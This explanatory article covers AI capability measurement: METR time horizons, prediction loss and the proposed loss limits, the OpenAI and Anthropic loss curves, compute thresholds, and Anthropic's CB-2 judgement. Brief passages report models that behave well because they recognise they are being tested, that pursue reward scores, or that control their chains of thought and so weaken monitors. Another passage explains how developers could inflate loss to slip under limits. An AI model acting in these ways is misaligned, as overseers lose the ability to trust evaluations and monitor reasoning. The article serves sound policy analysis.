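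### Measuring difficulty in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that doesn't need anchor models. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For some tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates instead. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

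chance of success = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the task's length in human working time, and h, the model's 50% time horizon, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The formula has the same form as Ho and colleagues', with log₂ h as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty, but each model, rather than each benchmark, has its own slope β. One unit on this scale is a doubling of working time. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averaged roughly 0.6 in the original tests. At that value, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

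The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work by itself. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A stricter success rate gives a much shorter horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. If the curve through its 50% and 80% horizons also held for short tasks, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The choice of success rate can also affect rankings. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 tied for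 the longest, at 20 minutes.

### Whose time, and on which tasks

Human working time, as a measure of task length, depends on who does the task. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which reports METR's original study, found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to complete tasks on METR's own code. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take a maintainer between 33 minutes and two hours. If METR timed maintainers instead, the models it tests would have much shorter time horizons.

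ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. METR's average human times leave out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

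A model's measured time horizon also depends on the mix of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that horizons in other fields differed in length but grew at similar rates, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Models also did worse on messier tasks and when METR judged their work as a whole. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six results between two and four hours in the original task set, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and concludes that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it for such contests.

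The time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

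### Running out of hard tasks

A time horizon becomes unreliable once a model can do most of the longest tasks in the set, because METR must then extend the curve beyond its data to find where success falls to 50%. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and the curve has a slope of 0.6. A model that solves 60% of them has a horizon of about 26 hours, while one that solves 70% has a horizon of 43 hours. If the set has ten tasks of that length, the two models differ by a single success. Lowering the slope to 0.4 would raise the second model's horizon from 43 hours to 69.

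This happened to METR's tests in 2026. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the 95% interval extended to 60 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Based partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

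Longer tasks are expensive to add. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and new models might solve the finished tasks soon afterwards. Open-ended work is also hard to add, because software often can't score it automatically.

METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new index, the MCI, along with time horizons and diagnostics for them. Fithian had recommended the month before that readers interpret time horizons together with diagnostic plots. METR also added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models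 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of one working week therefore describes tasks with checkable answers much better than it describes research as a whole.

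### Trends and levels

Researchers who use these measures can reply that the rate of progress matters more than the exact values. ErnestScribbler's recalculations support this, since the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, even though the horizons themselves changed much more. This is because if every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR assumed, every horizon is 2.3 times as long, but the doubling time is the same. Changing the anchors of the ECI likewise leaves the ratio between two rates of progress unchanged.

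The trend is less reliable if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose that horizons grow from one hour to 16 hours in a year, which is four doublings. If METR's testers on the longest tasks are twice as fast as those on the shortest, the 16-hour tasks will count as eight hours and the data will show only three doublings. The measured doubling time will be four months instead of three. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias, and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

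The trend also depends on the period. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. On the ECI, frontier progress was 90% faster from April 2024 than before. Ho and colleagues warn that their method for detecting such changes found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so they recommend using it only to flag cases for further study.

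Whether progress is speeding up can even depend on how the scale is written. Let A = e^C and B = e^D. The index formula then becomes

expected score = A^α / (A^α + B^α),

which predicts exactly the same scores. But capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one, so steady progress turns into accelerating progress. Epoch's scale treats a 10-point gain as equally impressive wherever it occurs. *General capability* objects that this spacing comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where a gain from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 115 to 130. Benchmark results may put models in the right order without showing how far apart they are.

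Trends are still useful for planning and for spotting changes worth investigating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, is about how much AI speeds up AI research, a question about rates. But a capability threshold depends on the level of capability, which can't be determined from a doubling time alone.

Suppose a policy requires action at a 40-hour horizon, and a model's measured horizon is 30 hours. If that measurement could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true horizon could be anywhere from 13 to 69 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the estimated date at which models cross the threshold by more than four months in either direction. People who agree on the doubling time could therefore still disagree about whether the policy already applies.

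A policy could instead set the threshold relative to another model, for instance at four times the horizon of GPT-5 on the same tasks. An error that lengthens every human completion time by the same factor would then cancel out. But whoever sets the threshold would still have to decide how dangerous a model with four times GPT-5's horizon would be.

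## Prediction loss as a measure, and the proposal to limit it

Capability indices and time horizons both need tasks that someone has to choose, mark and replace as models improve, whereas prediction loss needs only a text. The tester records how much probability a language model assigns to each token in the text, given the tokens before it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers use this measure to set shared limits on their progress. Anthropic replied less than two weeks later that a limit on loss would have serious drawbacks.

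### Loss as the length of a code

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "chocolate" gets 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it gets 0.05, the loss is 3.00. The log-perplexity of a text is the average loss over its tokens, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A log-perplexity of 0.76 gives a perplexity of 2.14, which means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

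Each loss is also the length of a code. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store for a reader who has the same model. Arithmetic coding comes very close to this length. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible token a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that actually occurs, then divides that share in the same way for the next token. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final interval is 1/64 wide, and it takes about 6 bits to name a number inside it. Greene puts the total overhead for long texts at a couple of bits. A model that predicts a text better can therefore be used to store it in less space.

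Lower prediction loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose every question in a test has two possible answers. One model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51, so its most probable answer is always correct, but its loss is 0.67. Another gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions out of ten and 0.05 on the tenth. It is wrong 10% of the time, but its loss is only 0.35, because it is confident when it is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off and finds that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

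### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large dataset. He published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures so that developers could start comparing models by this measure, although this would show competitors where OpenAI stood. The figures are for base models, which have been trained to predict text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, does not lower these figures.

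He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing which ones. He also expected the main current methods of auditing models' alignment to work less well at that level, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal in full. Developers would agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that currently read models' chains of thought. Lower loss means better prediction, so a developer would cross a loss limit by training a model whose loss falls below it.

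The published curve does not link 0.70 to a particular danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky comments in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The same post points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training and from models that reason at length. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress.

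### Tokens, bytes and the choice of text

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and each developer decides how to split text into tokens. Suppose two developers test their models on the same 6,000 bytes of code, and each model needs 1,200 nats for the whole text, so the two compress it equally well. The first developer's tokenizer splits the code into 1,400 tokens, for a loss of 0.857 per token, and the second's splits it into 2,000, for a loss of 0.60. A rule that forbids losses below 0.70 would catch only the second model. Under that rule, the first developer could improve its model until it needed just 980 nats for the text, but the second would have to stop at 1,400.

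Lecture notes on natural language processing list this as a standard weakness of the measure. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns that changing the vocabulary size is enough to lower perplexity, so comparisons across vocabularies are invalid. David Manheim raised the problem on the day OpenAI published its proposal. He wrote that because Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam quickly replied that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. Manheim answered that people who want a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave it to others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

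The replies are right about the arithmetic. Both models in the example have a loss of 0.20 nats per byte, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. But the per-token limit still has to be converted to a per-byte one, and the result does depend on the tokenizer. On this text, 0.70 nats per token is 0.163 per byte with the first tokenizer and 0.233 with the second. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 refers to OpenAI's tokens on OpenAI's test text, so a shared limit would need a new number.

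Even OpenAI's curve may mix two units of loss. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on the same code, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would be 0.859 per old token. The curve would then make a sizeable improvement on GPT-4's 0.91 look like almost none.

Loss per byte still depends on the choice of text and its formatting. If the 6,000 bytes of code use tabs for indentation and the tester replaces them with spaces, the file might grow to 7,200 bytes. The extra spaces are almost perfectly predictable, so a model's total loss stays at about 1,200 nats, and its loss per byte falls from 0.20 to 0.167 nats. This does no harm when every model is tested on the same file, but oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code,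 so the published values are not directly comparable.

A common text would solve that problem but make contamination (the presence of test material in the training data) harder to prevent. If a model has memorised 5% of the test text and predicts that part perfectly, its loss falls from 0.76 to 0.722 without any improvement on new text. A secret text avoids this only as long as it stays secret, and if it comes from one developer's codebase, that developer's models may predict its conventions better than other models do.

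### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The invariance theorem supports comparing total code lengths. A program can convert tokens to bytes and back, so the shortest program that prints the text as tokens and the shortest that prints it as bytes differ in length by at most the length of the converter. Splitting a long text into more tokens barely changes the total, but it increases the token count by which the tester divides to get the loss per token.

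The text may need to be very long, because the converter contains the whole vocabulary. A list of 200,000 tokens averaging six bytes each takes up to about 10 million bits. The text would need roughly 700 million tokens for the theorem alone to rule out the conversion as the source of a difference of 0.01 nats per token. The conversion's actual effect is probably far smaller than this worst case, but the theorem can't show this for a short text.

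Language models aren't shortest programs either. The theorem bears on them only indirectly, through an upper bound. A model, a decoder and the model's code for a text x together make a program that prints x, so

K(x) ≤ L(x) + S + c,

where L(x) is the model's total loss on x in bits, S is the size of the model and c covers the decoder. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters adds 16 trillion bits, so the bound says very little about a short text. Published losses leave S out, which is why memorising the test text pays. A memorised text costs almost nothing in L(x), but it takes up space in the model, and a full count would include that space.

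The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real model will predict two encodings of the same text equally well. Just as GPT-5.2 did worse on ARC puzzles with unfamiliar symbols, a model trained mostly on one code layout could do worse on another, and the ranking of two models could reverse. The theorem also doesn't cover switching to a different test text. A model's loss on Python places no limit on its loss on poetry, and the theorem doesn't connect either loss to what the model can do.

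### The acceleration of 2026

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR reported that the loss of OpenAI's models had started to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of held-out code from the company's own codebase. Leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model, they fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that point and about 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives METR's range as about four to ten times.

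How soon OpenAI would reach a limit of 0.70 depends on how fast its loss falls. 机器之心 puts the company's unreleased November model at 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, it would reach 0.70 in about 17 months and 0.68 in about 28.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and a model nicknamed Spud, from around March 2026, then combined two years of research at once. If that is right, the flat stretch and the steep one belong together, and the recent rate should fall once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The average fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which 机器之心 puts at 0.761, is about 0.04 a year. At that rate, 0.70 is about nine months away. gw doesn't claim that this account is definitely true, only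 that METR should have included it as the explanation to beat.

The test text may also exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact, since developers have trained recent models with more focus on code and OpenAI measures loss on code. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Measuring the same 13 models on other kinds of text would test Ord's suggestion. If their loss on novels and newspaper articles also fell about seven times faster, a shift towards code couldn't explain the break, but if it fell only twice as fast, much of the acceleration would be specific to code.

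The best evidence on other text comes from models that anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 open reasoning models on three mixes of text (web, code and miscellaneous), all newer than the models' training data, using a loss that did not depend on the tokenizer. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, though single datasets agreed less well, and he concluded that Ord's concern probably doesn't matter much. This is reassuring about ranking models by loss on code, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's curve. The 19 models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and differences that large can produce a high correlation even if some developers have shifted towards code.

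According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in capability as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis METR researchers proposed on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Before 2026, a model that learned to reason at greater length could gain on the ECI while its loss stayed the same. If such gains slowed as pretraining improved, loss could fall faster while the ECI kept rising at the same rate. METR presented this in a research note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

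### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Like Pachocki, he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. The table gives the figures for recent models that 机器之心 took from his charts. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

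| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Taken at face value, these numbers put all the models far beyond OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70. Claude 1, from March 2023, is also far beyond that range at 0.313, though nobody would regard it as more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra.

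oaoage reports that readers can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, but the slopes also depend on the unit. Between March 2023 and November 2026, the best loss in OpenAI's figures fell from 0.91 to 0.732 and the best in Anthropic's from 0.313 to 0.225. By subtraction, OpenAI improved about twice as much. In percentages, Anthropic improved more, by 28% to 20%.

It is fairer to compare how much each curve has steepened, because the unit cancels out as long as a company keeps the same tokenizer and test text. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by about 0.04 a year from then to the November internal model. The rate roughly doubled, compared with METR's factor of seven for OpenAI. This calculation uses only three models, but it suggests that much of the break in OpenAI's curve is specific to OpenAI, due either to its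 history, as gw argues, or to its test text.

The table also shows why loss is an attractive measure. Loss and AECI give the same order for 20 of the 21 pairs among the seven models. In the remaining pair, the August internal model has both a lower loss and a lower AECI than Opus 5.5. All seven models come from one developer within a few months, so their training was probably more similar than that of models from different companies or years would be.

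Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. 机器之心 lists further advantages from OpenAI's side of the argument. Loss condenses broad ability into one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and may give early warning of capabilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may introduce new risks. That timing is an advantage over the ECI, which needs a finished model.

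### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan's objections concern the use of loss as a limit. The most direct is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these examples from his charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
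| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002 and AECI rose by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. These comparisons use only one company's figures, so differences between companies' tokenizers or test texts can't explain them.

To estimate how much this matters over time, Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open reasoning models. A limit on loss would therefore leave progress at about 52% of its usual pace, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov points out that half speed may still be better than full speed, and might even be the right amount of slowdown. But the estimate assumes that open models resemble those of the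 leading companies, and that developers would not change their methods under a limit, when they would have good reason to put more effort into the stages it didn't cover.

### Making loss look worse

Under a limit on loss, developers would gain by making their score look worse than it should, the opposite of their incentive on a leaderboard. Kaplan argues that they would lose very little by doing this. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to release a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor could more easily catch the lie.

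Loss can rise even when a developer doesn't intend to cheat. 机器之心 describes several ways this can happen, drawn from Kaplan's article. A developer could change how it shrinks training updates towards the end of pretraining, or train partly on objectives other than next-token prediction. It could also leave the test text in a format that the model seldom saw in training. None of these changes necessarily weakens the finished model, because reinforcement learning follows.

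Deliberate manipulation can be simpler. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it can be arbitrarily capable. More subtly, a developer could give the model's own prediction 90% of the weight and spread the other 10% evenly over the vocabulary. This would raise the loss on most tokens by about −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then have a measured loss of about 0.78, above a limit of 0.70. Its ranking of possible tokens wouldn't change, and the developer could reverse the adjustment before using the model. An inspector with access to the raw probabilities could look for such a mixture and correct for it, but would find it much harder to show that a developer had chosen a training schedule to raise the loss.

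Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection in a comment on Manheim's post, saying it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities a developer cares about. Manheim replied that loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, though he accepted that intentional sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. Their positions are closer than they look, because loss is hard to manipulate in only one direction. A leaderboard has to prevent developers from faking a low loss, which is hard on unseen text because it requires real prediction, while a limit has to prevent them from faking a high loss, which requires no skill.

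### Whether a limit would make models riskier

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal. Kaplan also published results from an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. Four models that went through post-training together scored 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2), so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better.

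He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. The evidence also lacks the most important comparison, between a small base model with heavy reinforcement learning and a large one with light reinforcement learning at the same level of capability. That comparison would show which route is safer.

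OpenAI, by contrast, is concerned that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for chain-of-thought monitors to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. Kaplan concedes OpenAI's point but replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring, and he judges that limiting pretraining alone would carry the greater risk. Neither company has published measurements comparing the two effects.

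### A combination of measures

Kaplan's proposal extends Pachocki's more than it opposes it, since Pachocki had already written of perplexity "and other measurements". According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Outside evaluators would work within the companies, with access similar to an employee's, and test unreleased models. A developer might also wait some days after training a new internal model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

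Several measures together cover more than a single measure does, but developers would have to agree on how to combine them. Suppose there is one limit at a loss of 0.89 and another at an AECI of 145. GPT-4.5 crosses only the limit on loss, and o3 crosses only the limit on AECI. Both models would trigger a pause if crossing either limit were enough, but neither would if the rule required crossing both. The stricter rule, under which either limit is enough, would also trigger a pause when any one measure gives a false alarm, such as a low loss that comes from a contaminated test text. If the rule required crossing both limits, a developer could avoid a pause by raising its models' loss, however capable they become.

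## The thresholds that safety policies use now

Safety policies now base their thresholds on either the computation used to train a model or what the model can do. Legislators have mostly chosen computation, while AI companies use written descriptions of capabilities in their own safety frameworks. Limits on prediction loss are still only a proposal.

### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model is capable enough to fall in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations. It requires large developers of such models to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according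 to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025).

Counting operations doesn't require anyone to choose test questions, weight them or mark the answers. A common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. A developer can work this out before training starts, and poor performance by the finished model doesn't lower the count.

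Encoding still has a small effect. If a different tokenizer split the same text into 17 trillion tokens, training would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. The developer would actually perform the extra operations, whereas the tokenizer's effect on prediction loss is a quirk of measurement, but the model would still be trained on the same text.

The larger choice is which operations to count. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The AI Act's recitals also mention generating synthetic training data. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating data with another model. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.1 × 10^26 with it, so the model passes 10^26 only if the synthetic data counts.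 Someone also has to decide whether any of a large model's compute counts toward a small model trained on its answers.

Even an agreed count of training operations is a poor guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes him as adding that many used "considerably less", and reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. By that figure, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models as California defines them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, in which case Anthropic could still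 be subject to the law.

A fixed figure also corresponds to a different level of capability each year. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about 25 months. Legislators could keep lowering the figure, but it would then cover more developers and smaller computers. backslashN raises a related worry about international agreements to monitor large computing clusters. One such plan assumed that developers could safely publish their algorithmic advances because every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to exploit those advances.

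Training compute also leaves out whatever happens after training. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that the same model can score far higher with a better harness or more time to reason, neither of which changes its training compute.

These weaknesses matter less if regulators use the figure only to choose which models to examine more closely, which is roughly how the AI Act uses it. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the figure on other grounds, including its benchmark results. This makes the threshold more accurate, but using benchmarks means that the choice of tasks matters again.

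### Capability thresholds in words

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts that even a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon of this kind.

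Other developers use similar language. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to helping people with low to medium resources in ways that add to expected harm on a severe scale. None of these definitions gives a benchmark or a score.

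Words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully" don't specify how large an effect must be, and they also need a baseline. Suppose novices can complete 10% of the steps in a laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 20% with the AI models of 2023 and 25% with a new model. The new model makes them two and a half times as successful as the tools of 2021 did, but only a quarter more successful than the models of 2023 did. OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Two companies could therefore run the same experiment, get the same results and reach different conclusions.

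### From the definition to the decision

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and decided that it had not reached CB-2. The policy sets no score for that threshold but describes it in unusual detail. It concerns a team that might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit experts who number in the hundreds worldwide. The model must help with the whole process, from design to dissemination, and the weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

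No one can safely test this directly, so Anthropic needed substitute tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which participants used the model on one of two scenarios and experts graded their written reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Neither is a weapon, so Anthropic had to judge how far success or failure would carry over to weapons. The model might have seemed stronger or weaker on two other scenarios.

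The exercise probably understated what a determined team could achieve. Participants had 16 hours, whereas a real weapons programme could take months. They also reported significant operational problems, some of which came from the product and its tools rather than the model. A team with a better harness might avoid those problems. On the other hand, the exercise ended with a written plan, which is easier to produce than a working organism, so it left out some of the obstacles.

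The results themselves don't all point the same way:

| Measure | Result for Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score for any report | 3 out of 10 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days (8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Bacteriophage participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who thought so | 14 of 16 |

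Mythos 5.2 would easily have passed a cut-off based on whether most participants could not have finished without the model, but no report would have come close to a feasibility cut-off of 5. There are good reasons to give feasibility more weight. The other three figures are opinions about how the task would have gone without the model, which no comparison group tested. They also mostly measure time saved, while CB-2 is about replacing expertise, and a model could save a specialist three weeks of reading without being able to replace the specialist.

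A more direct test of substitution would compare teams that have the model but no specialist with teams that have a specialist but no model. In the exercise, a team of bacteriophage experts wrote the report with the highest overall score, which suggests that expertise still helped, but one report is weak evidence.

Anthropic again used expert judgement to turn the results into a decision. It concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It had reasoned similarly about two earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places that model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the newer model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1.

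Treating one weakness as disqualifying is an aggregation rule, much like judging a system by its worst subject. This rule suits a threshold about replacing a specialist, because a specialist who couldn't tell a good idea from a bad one would be of little use. But the policy's scenario involves a team with its own well-trained scientists, who might catch some of the model's mistakes. If they could, the weakness might not be disqualifying when the model works with the team.

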